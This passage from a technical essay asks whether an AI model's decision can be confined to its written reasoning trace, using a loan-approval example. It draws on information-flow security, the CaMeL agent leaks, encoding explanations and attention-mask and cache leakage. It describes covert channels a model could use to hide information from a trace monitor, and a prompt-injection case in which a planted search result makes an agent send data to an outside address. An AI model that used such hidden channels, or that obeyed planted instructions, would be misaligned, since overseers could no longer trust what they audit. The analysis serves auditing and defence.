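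The trace can also carry a verdict that the model has already reached. The model that usually writes "This applicant" for people from 12345 and "The applicant" for everyone else could be changed only in its deciding stage, so that it refuses whenever the first word of the trace is "This". Holding the trace fixed would then fix the decision, whatever the application contains, so the system would pass the test it failed before. Yet it would still refuse 99.9% of applicants from 12345 and 0.1% of the rest, and the sentences about income and debts would have no effect. Wang and colleagues warn of a related risk in training, where the model may learn to write traces that "simply reveal the answer" if the reasoning alone has to determine the answer from the start.

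A further condition, minimality, would exclude only some of these cases. It is one of the conditions that Seddik and Fard (2026) propose in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, which studies models that reason in lists of numbers instead of text. Minimality requires the intermediate step to keep what the output needs and discard the rest of the input. For example, if a question about whether 13 is prime comes with a remark about *Hamlet*, the intermediate step should drop the remark. Applied to written traces, minimality would exclude the copied application but favor the one-word code, which conveys the verdict and almost nothing else. Seddik and Fard deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition because they regard it as a property of an observer.

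### Lampson's bill

A program can leak data through an output it is supposed to produce. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. The customer can block the program from writing files or sending messages, but the owner still has to receive a bill. The program could encode the data in the bill, for example in the last digits of the amount.

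Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel, as distinct from storage, such as files, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. In a covert channel, a program might vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program could detect the slowdown. Lampson estimates that the leak through the bill falls to "a few bits or tens of bits" if the customer restricts the bill's form. To remove the leak entirely, the customer would have to calculate the bill from the vendor's published prices. The service could then only accept or reject the job.

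A trace is a legitimate channel in the same sense, but Lampson's complete remedy does not suit it. If the bank could work out from fixed rules what every trace should contain, it would have little need for a model to write one. Restricting the trace's form is more practical, although free text leaves far more room for hidden information than a bill does. A shared code is also easier to establish than between Lampson's program and its owner, because the same model, with the same weights, may both write the trace and make the decision.

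### Why a single known route still helps

Even so, the claim that the trace is the only route narrows down where the bank has to look and where it can intervene. In Rushby's device, once engineers have shown that Red can reach Black only through Crypto and Bypass, a reviewer looking for leaks can concentrate on those two components, even if the software in Red is large and untrustworthy.

For the bank, the benefit follows from a short calculation. If the trace-only property holds, the chance of decision d for application x is

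p(d | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) p(d | t),

where the sum covers every possible trace. The application appears only in the first factor. It follows that the refusal rates of two applicants can differ by no more than their trace distributions do, measured by the largest gap in probability for any set of traces. Suppose the bank rewrites every trace before the decision, and the rewritten traces for two zip codes differ by at most two percentage points on this measure. The refusal rates then differ by at most two points as well. In an ordinary model, rewriting the trace gives no such assurance, because the deciding stage can still look up the zip code.

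The bound is hard to use because there are far too many possible traces to estimate their distribution by counting. An auditor could train a classifier to guess the zip code from the trace. Success would prove that the trace carries the information, but if the classifier failed, the deciding model might still recognize a pattern that it missed. If the auditor only wants to know whether the bank treats two districts differently, comparing the decisions directly is simpler.

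The guarantee is more useful for investigating and correcting a particular decision. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "Borrowers in this area often default," and an auditor deletes it and runs the deciding stage again. If that stage can use only the trace, the new result shows how the system decides without the sentence. In an ordinary model, the deciding stage might draw the same conclusion from the zip code in the application, so the deletion could appear to make no difference.

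Deleting that sentence would not remove a code in the opening word, and a reviewer who reads one file would see nothing odd about "This applicant". Someone who compared a thousand files from each district would probably notice the pattern and could have software replace the opening with a standard one before the deciding stage reads it.

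## Implicit flows through branches, omissions and selection

The words "This applicant" state nothing about where anyone lives. In the last example they revealed the zip code anyway, because the model chose them for one district and different words for the other. Ordinary programs can leak information in the same way. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give this example, in which x is a secret that is either 0 or 1:

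```
y := 1;
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When the program ends, y equals x, although no line copies x into y. If x is 1, the program skips the second assignment, but y still reveals x. Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow, in which x determines whether the program executes a statement that changes y. An explicit flow, such as y := x, transfers the value directly.

### Labelling the program's position

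The standard remedy is to label the program's current position as well as its variables. Denning credits this idea to Fenton, who used it in the early 1970s in his abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine. When the machine enters a conditional, it joins the condition's label to the label of its current position, and it restores the old label when it leaves. When x is secret, the position inside "if x = 0" is also secret, because reaching it reveals that x is 0. The machine does not carry out assignments to public variables from a secret position.

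If y is public, the machine therefore blocks y := 0, and y stays at 1 whatever x is. Fenton proved that this check is enough if every variable keeps the same label throughout the run. The machine can ignore the branches it doesn't take, because it would have blocked any forbidden assignment in them.

Denning and Denning moved the check into the compiler, which applies it to both branches before the program runs. They also showed that a program can contain branches that the programmer didn't write. One of their programs repeatedly adds a secret number to a running total and writes the count of additions to a public file. None of its conditions depends on the secret, but an error stops the program when the total exceeds the largest number the computer can store. If that limit is 1,000,000 and the last count is 20, the secret must be between about 47,600 and 50,000. Their solution is to switch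 off all such errors except those for which the programmer has written an explicit response, which the compiler can check like any other code.

### Fenton's example

Fixed labels are awkward for software with unpredictable input, since the same variable may hold public data at one moment and secret data the next. Many monitors therefore let labels change as the program runs. Each assignment sets the variable's label to the join of the labels of the data used and the label of the current position in the program.

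Fenton found a short program that defeats such a monitor. Here a is secret, and b and c start out public:

```
1  b := false; c := false;
2  if not a then c := true;
3  if not c then b := true
```

| Line | Run in which a is true | Run in which a is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b and c are false and public | b and c are false and public |
| 2 | The program skips the assignment, so c stays false and public | c becomes true, and the monitor labels it secret |
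| 3 | c is false and public, so b becomes true and stays public | c is true, so the program skips the assignment, and b stays false and public |

In both runs, b ends up equal to a, with a public label. The error occurs on line 2 when a is true. At that point c is still false only because a is true, so c should be secret. But the monitor changes a variable's label only when it executes an assignment to that variable, and it executes no assignment to c in this run.

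Denning shows that the leak still occurs if one process runs line 2 and another then runs line 3, with c shared between them. Some monitors of the time never lowered a process's label once it had risen, but this doesn't stop the leak because the second process starts with a public label. The bank's system has a similar structure. One stage writes a trace and another reads it, and information can reach the second stage through what the first leaves out.

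In Denning's repair, the compiler determines from the program text that line 2 might change c. It then inserts an instruction after the conditional that raises c's label whether or not the assignment took place.

### Stopping the program instead

A monitor can also prevent the leak without analyzing the text. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) developed such a check, now known as no-sensitive-upgrade, which stops the program whenever an assignment from a secret position would turn a public variable secret. In Fenton's program, the run in which a is false stops at line 2, while the other run finishes with b true and public. Anyone who can see whether the program finished still learns a, but termination-insensitive definitions already allow this leak of at most one bit per run.

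The check also stops harmless programs. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that it ends the run even if the program never uses the variable again. Suppose the bank's software contains the line "if zip = 12345 then note := 1", where note starts out trusted and nothing ever reads it. The integrity version of the check would halt the software on every applicant from 12345.

In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, Austin and Flanagan call a variable like c partially leaked, because its label is private on some runs and public on others. Their looser check, permissive-upgrade, allows the assignment, marks the variable as partially leaked, and stops the program only if it later branches on that variable. This check would allow the bank's note but stop Fenton's program at line 3.

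No refinement of this kind can remove this limitation completely. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, Russo and Sabelfeld proved that a sound monitor that watches only the current run must reject some programs that a standard static analysis would certify, if both let labels change.

### Two leaks in an agent system

Fenton's problem has reappeared in software for AI agents. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in CaMeL, a system that labels an agent's data by source and restricts what the agent may do with it. In the paper's example, an attacker wants to learn whether a customer's bank balance is above a threshold.

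CaMeL blocks the obvious attempt to leak the balance, which is to send an email from inside a conditional on it, because whether the program reaches that line depends on a secret. But when a conditional only updates a variable, CaMeL raises that variable's label only on the branch that runs. A program with the same structure as Fenton's can therefore end with a variable that matches the secret but still has a public label, and CaMeL lets the program act on that variable.

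The other leak is outside the tracked program. CaMeL's tracker runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts. Whether the tracker blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate a one-bit leak, but CaMeL doesn't track the loop, and repeated attempts can reveal a different bit each time. Twenty bits are enough to identify any whole-dollar amount up to $1 million.

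CaMeL's tracking works where it applies, but it doesn't cover the assignment that the program skips or the loop around the program. Garby and colleagues stress that they are not accusing CaMeL's designers of carelessness.

LLMBDA, a small programming language, applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations with a model. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false, sends the message "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks the model for x. LLMBDA stops the program at the conditional message because the conversation so far is public, but whether the program reaches that message depends on the secret.

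Whether a program finishes can still reveal something about its secrets, and Garby and colleagues prove a limit on how much. For two runs that differ only in their secrets, the statistical distance between their visible results (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most the average of the two runs' chances of never finishing. If the program always finishes with one secret but fails to finish 4% of the time with another, the distance is at most 0.02. The limit applies to a single run, so a loop that repeatedly restarts the program could still accumulate information.

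A loop could also undo the bank's guarantee even if the deciding stage worked perfectly. Suppose that stage reads only the trace and, for one trace, refuses the loan 30% of the time. The surrounding software uses the first answer for most applicants, but for those from 12345 it discards any approval and runs the stage once more. Their refusal rate for the same trace is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%. Every call to the deciding model satisfies the trace-only property, but the system as a whole doesn't.

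### Models that select before they predict

Machine learning researchers met a similar problem when they tried to build models whose explanations would be faithful by design. In 2016, Lei and colleagues proposed using one neural network to select a few words from a text and another to make a prediction from them. In 2020, Jain and colleagues proposed a version that trains the predictor separately on text already extracted. In both designs, the selected words are the predictor's only source of information about the case.

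The selector, however, reads everything, so its choice of words can depend on all of it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this effect with images of handwritten digits, letting the selector pass on only one of each image's 784 pixels. With L2X, an existing method that trains the selector and predictor together, the predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time.

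One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish a 3 from an 8. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned which digit each position stood for. A single choice among 784 positions is more than enough to identify one of ten digits.

To confirm this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly selected pixels. Because the positions were random, the evaluator could learn only what the pixels themselves indicated about the digit. Given L2X's selections, it was right 11.4% of the time, when guessing would score about 10%. On chest X-rays, L2X detected enlarged hearts with 75.0% accuracy, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same selections. About half the patients had the condition, so guessing would score about 50%.

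The proposed remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor itself on random selections so that it never learns a private code. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8%, and the independent evaluator scored 86.7% using REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists compared four methods on the chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, while L2X came last at 3.57.

Jethani and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, in which every selected item is relevant but the selector leaves out the reason for selecting it. Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can check the troponin level and then pass only the appropriate image to the predictor. The predictor can infer from the type of image whether the level was abnormal,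 but the explanation omits troponin.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this observation into a formal definition. Their numerical example can be adapted to the bank. Suppose half of the applicants have a good income, half have low debts and half live in 12345, all independently of one another. The decision follows income 90% of the time for applicants outside 12345, and debts 90% of the time for those inside it. For each applicant, the trace reports only the figure that the decision usually follows.

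Among all applicants with a good income, 70% get a loan. The rate is 90% for those outside 12345 and 50% for those inside, where income makes no difference to the decision. Among applicants whose trace reports a good income, 90% get a loan. This rate is 20 points higher because the choice to report income reveals that the applicant lives outside 12345.

In general, let v be the set of items that an explanation selects and x_v their values. Let E_v equal 1 if the method selects exactly those items for this case, and 0 otherwise. In the bank's notation, an explanation encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

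p(D | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(D | x_v).

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 0.7. When the two sides are equal for every explanation that occurs, the method's selection of these items adds no information beyond the items themselves. Puli and colleagues call such an explanation "what you see is what you get". A method that always selects the same items can't encode, because its selection never varies.

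The deciding stage in this example needs only the trace, so the system can satisfy the trace-only property. But of two applicants with good incomes and high debts, the one outside zip code 12345 gets a trace about income and a 90% chance of approval, while the one inside it gets a trace about debts and a 90% chance of refusal. Both traces are true, and neither mentions the zip code.

Some standard tests of explanations fail to detect this. ROAR, one such test, hides the selected items and trains a new model to predict the answer from the rest. The worse the new model predicts, the better the explanation scores. In the bank's example, hiding the one figure that counts leaves only the other figure and the zip code, which together are useless for predicting the decision. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives such an explanation its best possible score.

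Puli and colleagues also found that REAL-X usually omits the input that controls the branch when it can select only one input. It did so in at least 80% of simulated cases and in every case of an image task. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, where REAL-X could select several inputs at a small penalty for each, it always selected the controlling input, while three jointly trained methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. Preventing a private code is therefore not enough if the explanation is too small to include the input that determined the selection.

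Language models can leave out the controlling information even when they have room for it. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to judge the opinion of the movie and list the words that mattered, including every word it had used to choose them. In over 70% of reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the closing sentence that determined which one applied. This is the same omission as the bank's missing zip code, although the reviews were artificial and the model dates from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

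### Omissions, order, length and tool calls

Puli and colleagues' definition covers explanations that select parts of the input, and they leave extending it to free text for future work. But a model also selects what to include when it writes a reasoning trace, and it has more choices than when it only selects parts of the input.

The most important choice is probably what to leave out. A loan application contains dozens of facts, and a short trace has to omit most of them. If the model mentions a missed payment when the applicant lives in one district and omits it when the applicant lives in another, every individual trace can be accurate. An auditor who has the application can list what the trace omits, but the list will be long and most of the omissions will be innocent.

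The order of points can also carry information. Five points can appear in 120 different orders, enough to encode almost seven bits, and one bit would be enough to separate 12345 from everywhere else. Software could remove this channel by sorting the points before the deciding stage reads them, but sorting would also scramble any argument in which one point depends on another.

Length works like the count in Denning and Denning's overflowing program, where the only message was how far the program got. If the model stops after two reasons for some applicants and continues to a fourth for others, the deciding stage can respond to the number. (The time the model takes to respond may reveal the same thing without any text.)

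All three channels are compatible with the trace-only property because omissions, order and length are features of the text. But they weaken the other claim, that a reader can understand what the text conveys.

Tool calls are different because they may take place outside the text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and normally passes what it finds to a program that runs code. A planted search result contains an instruction to send everything to an outside address first, and the agent obeys. Apart from that address, the resulting call contains only the agent's research notes. Searching the notes for copied instructions would not reveal that the planted result affected which tool the agent used.

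The bank's model might similarly request an extra credit check only for applicants from certain districts. If the trace records the request and its result, the auditor can see both, and the trace-only property covers them. If the result goes straight to the deciding stage, it is a second route. A signal telling that stage that a check took place is also a second route, even if the result never arrives.

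### Branches without program text

Denning's repair requires the compiler to read the branch that the program didn't take. In Fenton's program, the compiler can detect from the code that line 2 might change c. A language model performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether it goes on to write about income or debts, and no line in its software corresponds to "if zip = 12345, mention the debts". Cai and colleagues describe the model's branching as happening invisibly within its weights. To account for the branches not taken, a compiler would have to consider every other trace the model might have written.

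Garby and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling the whole conversation. Whatever the model writes gets the join of the labels of everything it has been told, which covers every hidden branch without anyone having to find it. This is sound but coarse, because every trace would be as untrusted as the application, and the bank would still have to decide whether to endorse it.

The alternative is to consider what the agent would have done with a different input. NeuroTaint, an auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, judges whether a source affected a tool call by assessing if the agent would still have made the call without that source or with neutral text in its place. It works from logs after the event and relies partly on a language model's judgment, so its verdicts are estimates. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, which also included copied and stored content, it found 93.5%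 of the flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. This accuracy is useful for investigations but falls well short of a guarantee.

The bank can test its own model more directly by taking one application, generating 100 traces with the original zip code and 100 with another, and counting how often each fact appears. If the missed payment appears in 80 traces for one zip code and 50 for the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the auditor has to know what to count, and averages over many applications can hide an effect. If the model mentions missed payments in 12345 more often for low-income applicants and less often for high-income ones, the two differences could cancel out.

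## Attention masks inside a single model

The most direct way to keep the zip code out of the bank's decision is to stop the positions that produce the decision from attending to the application. An attention mask does this without changing the weights, and engineers can check it in the surrounding code. But the zip code can bypass the text of the trace either through direct attention or through the keys and values stored at the trace's positions, and the mask blocks only direct attention.

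### How a mask works

When the model compares a query with a key, the result is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A mask adds a number to each score beforehand. *ParaThinker* (2025), which describes a model that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, gives the formula

weight = softmax((q · k + M) / √d),

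where q is the query, k is the key and d is the length of each. M is 0 where the designers allow attention and minus infinity where they don't. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, a masked position gets zero weight and its value contributes nothing.

Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for the zip code, 1 for "modest" and 0 for "debts". The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%. Masking the zip code changes them to 0%, 73% and 27%.

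Models that write from left to right already use a mask that stops each position from attending to later ones. The bank would add a second mask to stop the decision's positions from attending to the application. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so if "refuse" comes straight after the trace, the model predicts it from the trace's last position, which can still attend to the application. The bank can avoid this by putting a fixed marker such as "Decision:" between the trace and the decision and applying the second mask to the marker too.

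### The route through the second layer

Take a model with two layers and three positions: the zip code (z), the word "modest" in the trace (t) and the marker "Decision:" (d). Let h⁰ be the hidden state at a position before the first layer, when it depends only on the token there, and let h¹ and h² be the states after each layer. If f stands for whatever a layer computes, the masked model works like this:

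h¹(t) = f(h⁰(t), h⁰(z))
h¹(d) = f(h⁰(d), h⁰(t))
h²(d) = f(h¹(d), h¹(t))

After the first layer, the state at the marker depends only on the marker and the word "modest". In a one-layer model, the mask would therefore work. But the position of "modest" attended to the zip code at that same layer, because the model needs the application to write the trace. At the second layer, the marker attends to "modest". Substituting the first line into the third gives

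h²(d) = f(h¹(d), f(h⁰(t), h⁰(z))).

The zip code is in the formula for the decision, even though the mask never let the decision attend to it.

Weights that use this route are easy to choose. Suppose one entry in the zip code's hidden state is 1 for 12345 and 0 for every other code. The first layer copies that entry to the position of "modest", and the second copies it from there to the marker. A 1 at the marker makes "refuse" more likely, even though the trace contains the same word for every applicant.

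Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show in *Decodable but Not Faithful* how strong this route can be. They trained two-layer models on artificial examples, each with a written rationale followed by a claim. They then ran a model on one example but replaced the hidden states at the rationale's positions with states from another example, leaving the words unchanged. When they replaced the states after the first layer, the claim matched the new states in 73–89% of 64 cases for models trained to keep the relevant information in those states, and in 31% for a model without that training. Replacing the states after the second layer never had this effect, because no later layer could read them. The experiment used no mask, but it shows that hidden states at the positions of an explanation can affect a model's claim more than the words written there.

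### How much the cache can hold

The stored keys and values can hold far more than a zip code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 80 for the 70-billion-parameter version, with 8 key-value heads of size 128 per layer in both. In the smaller model, each token's cache entry therefore holds 65,536 numbers (2 × 32 × 8 × 128), or about 1.05 million bits at 16 bits each, roughly 62,000 times the 17 bits of the token itself.

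In an ordinary model, the tokens in view determine everything in the cache. The mask lets the decision attend only to the trace, but the model computed the trace's cache entries with the application in context, so the words of the trace alone are not enough to reproduce them.

These figures are upper limits, and a model might use very little of the space. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured what the entries contain. The researchers trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one, and their software then deleted the block from the cache. Later tokens could attend to the summary but not to the block. However, the model had computed the summary's keys and values while the block was still in the cache.

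To test for leaks, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a mathematics trace, whose summary had nothing to do with the passcode. They trained a probe to predict the digits from the summary's keys and values. The probe got 65% of the digits right for an 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 10% for guessing. It also recovered 27% and 23% of the digits, respectively, from the next summary, which could not attend to the block. The probe did no better than chance on a summary written before the passcode appeared.

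A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues kept the text of each summary and recomputed its keys and values without the block. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may have come from running the model in a way it was not trained for. Still, because the text of the summaries was unchanged, the 15-point drop is good evidence that the model relied on more than that text.

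The leak does not seem to depend on special training. In a small four-layer model, it stayed about the same throughout training while the model got better at its task, and some of the signal remained seven blocks later. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the architecture.

### Gist tokens

Other researchers have deliberately used the same kind of mask to send information through hidden states. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, wanted to avoid processing the same long instructions repeatedly. They added a "gist" token to the model's vocabulary, placed it after the instruction, and masked the instruction from everything after the gist token. The model could follow the instruction only if it stored what it needed in the hidden states at the gist token, and it learned to do so through ordinary training with this mask.

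One gist token was usually enough, which compressed instructions by up to 26 times. ChatGPT compared the masked model's answers with those of a model that could attend to the whole instruction, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. On instructions not in the training data, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with one gist token won 49.7% of the comparisons. A model given one keyword from the instruction instead of a gist token won 29.3%, and a model given no instruction won 25.4%.

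The gist token is the same for every instruction, so a monitor that read its text would learn nothing about the instruction, even though the model's answers were almost as good as if it had the full instruction. If the bank trained its model with a mask between the application and the decision, and rewarded only accurate decisions, training would create the same incentive to store the application in the trace's hidden states.

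Later systems apply the idea to longer texts. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) places gist tokens at the end of each sentence, and later sentences attend to those tokens instead of the original words. Similarly, in *HybridThinker* (2026), most later reasoning steps attend to "memory tokens" instead of the text of earlier steps. A monitor that reads every step in such a trace could be reading text that the later steps never used directly.

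### CASE

CASE, the method from Wang and colleagues, uses a mask for the bank's purpose and combines it with extra training on four sets of examples:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers, written by a stronger model
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer
- questions with a misleading hint, such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is" followed by a wrong option, but with the original reasoning and answer
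- the original reasoning and answers with the question removed

In the first set, the model learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer. In the other three, it learns to produce only the answer that goes with the reasoning, so it isn't trained to write false reasoning. The mask is applied only after training, when the model writes an answer, and it covers every layer and attention head.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions that require some general knowledge, and LogiQA tests logic. The table gives accuracy and the direct effect, both as percentages. The direct effect is the share of answers that change when only the question changes.

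| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, untuned | Accuracy, mask only | Accuracy, CASE | Direct effect, untuned | Direct effect, mask only | Direct effect, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 35.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Easy, Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 40.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| ARC-Easy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.6 | 80.8 | 87.4 | 42.6 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 86.2 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 32.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
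| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 91.8 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 38.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek | 72.8 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 41.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| StrategyQA, Llama | 60.8 | 61.0 | 76.6 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen | 74.0 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 19.8 | 30.8 | 36.6 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek | 60.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 22.4 | 35.4 | 17.8 |
| LogiQA, Llama | 45.0 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| LogiQA, Qwen | 52.0 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 20.2 | 15.8 | 13.6 |
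| LogiQA, DeepSeek | 26.0 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.4 | 18.0 |

On the science questions, the mask accounted for most of the reduction in direct effect. Without any extra training, it cut Llama's direct effect on ARC-Easy from 35.8% to 1.8%, and with the full method only one answer in 500 changed. The mask also made Llama's answers depend far more on the trace. When the researchers replaced the trace with dots, the masked Llama changed 61.0% of its ARC-Easy answers, compared with 4.2% for the untuned Llama.

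The drawbacks were modest. The mask alone lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on the science questions by about five or six points, but the extra training more than made up for this. Llama took 4.55 seconds per question with CASE and 3.14 seconds untuned.

These good results suggest that the models made little use of the hidden-state route on these questions. But they cover only three models on particular benchmarks, and the measure counts only changed answers. If the question moved the probability of an answer from 95% to 70%, the test would usually miss it.

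The mask also left part of the input visible. On multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues masked the question but not the answer options, because the model needs them to turn its reasoning into a letter. On StrategyQA, they masked only 80% of the question's tokens so that the model could still tell which statement it was judging. For the bank, leaving "approve" and "refuse" visible would be harmless because they are the same for every applicant, but an exam question's options differ each time and may give away the answer.

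The method did worst on StrategyQA. With CASE, the direct effect was higher than in the untuned model for Llama and Qwen, and with the mask alone it was higher for all three models. When Wang and colleagues varied how much of the question they masked for Llama after the extra training, the direct effect rose from 22.6% with no masking to 48.0% with 80% masked and 65.0% with all of it masked. They attribute the rise to the model losing information it needs for a stable true-or-false decision.

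That can explain unstable answers, but probably not the 65%. If the model's answer depended only on the unchanged reasoning, it would have the same chance of being "true" before and after the researchers replaced the question, and the two answers would differ at most half the time on average. The replaced question therefore seems to have affected the answer even when the mask covered all of it, most likely through the hidden states at the unmasked positions.

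### What the proof covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a proposition about the mask. If z is the instruction, y is the answer and h is the set of hidden states at the trace's positions, then

p(y | z, h) = p(y | h).

If the mask covers the whole instruction, the instruction makes no further difference to the answer once the hidden states are fixed. In the experiments, some of the instruction stayed visible. Even with a full mask, this proposition does not establish the trace-only property, which fixes only the text of the trace. Two applicants from different districts may have identical traces but different hidden states, and the proposition allows the model to approve one and refuse the other.

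Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask does not remove information about the instruction from those hidden states. The proposition therefore does not show that a masked model meets their definition of a faithful process, which holds the text fixed.

They also tried deleting the instruction and letting the trained Llama answer from the text of its reasoning, an approach the next section covers. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the mask, at 93.8% against 94.4% on ARC-Easy and 85.6% against 86.8% on ARC-Challenge. Surprisingly, the direct effect was 20.2% and 18.0% after deletion but only 0.2% and 0.8% with the mask.

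Taken at face value, this would mean that a deleted question influences the answer more than a masked one. Wang and colleagues point out that deletion also changes the hidden states at the trace's positions, while the mask preserves them. This change could make the model less accurate or less certain, but a question the model never receives can't affect its answer. The changed answers must have another cause, perhaps random sampling or differences in the answer options. The score therefore does not cleanly measure the direct route, and the comparison does not show that a mask isolates the decision better than deletion.

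### A mask for explaining Go positions

Ananthula and Kumarappan propose a similar mask for a model that comments on the board game Go. The model receives a board position, writes an explanation and then makes claims, such as which side is likely to win. Explanation tokens may attend to the board and to earlier explanation tokens. Claim tokens may attend only to a window of explanation tokens, not to the board or to other claims. The researchers write that this makes it "structurally impossible" for the claims to bypass the explanation.

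This is true of direct attention, but it is false if "the explanation" means the words, because the explanation's positions attend to the whole board. The board plays the role of the zip code in the two-layer example, and the explanation plays the role of "modest". From the second layer on, the claims can draw on anything about the board that the explanation's positions have stored.

Another experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan shows how far a model's hidden states can diverge from its words. A small model received a short computer program, wrote an explanation and then labeled the program on twelve points, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. They also trained a classifier to predict the correct labels from the hidden states at the explanation's positions, and trained the model to make this easier. The classifier was right 98.6% of the time on average, compared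 with 28.6% when the model did not have that training. A version whose mask let the labels attend only to the explanation also reached 98.6%.

The explanations described other programs. One model correctly labeled the running time of selection sort, which puts a list in order, as growing with the square of the list's length, but its explanation began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." Another model described a simple cipher as a search for the longest palindrome. About 18% of the explanations the researchers reviewed gave the correct running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possibilities.

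Ananthula and Kumarappan call information decodable if a classifier can recover it from the hidden states, and they call an explanation unfaithful here if it describes a different program from the one in the labels. Training the model to make the information more decodable did not make its explanations more faithful, even when they raised the weight on that part of the training up to 10,000-fold. That part acted on the hidden states and did not reward the model for writing the right words.

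The researchers deliberately trained the model to write irrelevant explanations by pairing programs in the training data with explanations of other programs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary model would do this. But it shows that the hidden states beneath a false explanation can contain the correct answer, which is enough to undermine a guarantee that relies on the mask alone.

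The masked version gives some evidence that the model can use that information. In a simpler test with three labels, 80% of the model's labels were correct when they could attend only to the explanation. A manual review of 20 examples found no correct explanations but 7 correct labels. This evidence is weaker than the rest because a model can guess common labels. The software that turned the output into text was also faulty, and Ananthula and Kumarappan did not repeat the masked version after fixing it.

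### When a mask would be enough

A mask must block chains of attention from the application to the decision, as well as direct links. In a graph of the mask, an arrow runs from one position to another whenever the second may attend to the first. If no chain of arrows leads from the application to the position that produces the decision, the application can affect the decision only through the choice of words in the trace.

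The proof goes layer by layer. A position is clean if no chain reaches it from the application. Before the first layer, the hidden state at a clean position depends only on its own token. At each layer, a clean position can attend only to clean positions, since an arrow from a position that isn't clean would complete a chain from the application. So after every layer, its hidden state depends only on the tokens at clean positions.

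The mask has to apply at every layer and in every attention head. Position numbering matters too. If the model numbers its tokens from the start of the application, a long application gives the trace higher numbers than a short one, and the decision might depend on them.

*Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) describes a mask that meets this condition for a different purpose. The model answers several questions about several documents in one pass. Each answer can attend to a shared instruction, its own document and its own question, but not to the other documents or questions. The shared instruction comes first and can't attend to any of them, so it can't pass information between them. The method also numbers each answer's tokens as if its question were the only one, so the position numbers carry no information about the other questions.

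The bank can't meet the condition in a single pass. The trace has to attend to the application to include anything about the applicant, and the decision has to attend to the trace, so there is already a path from the application to the decision. Masking the application from the trace as well would break this path, but the model would then be generating reasons without access to the application.

Processing the trace twice solves this problem. The model first writes the trace with access to the application. The software then discards the hidden states from that pass and recomputes them from the trace's words alone, with the application masked from both the trace and the decision. The decision attends only to the recomputed states, so information about the application can reach it only through the words of the trace.

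## Deciding from the text alone in a fresh context

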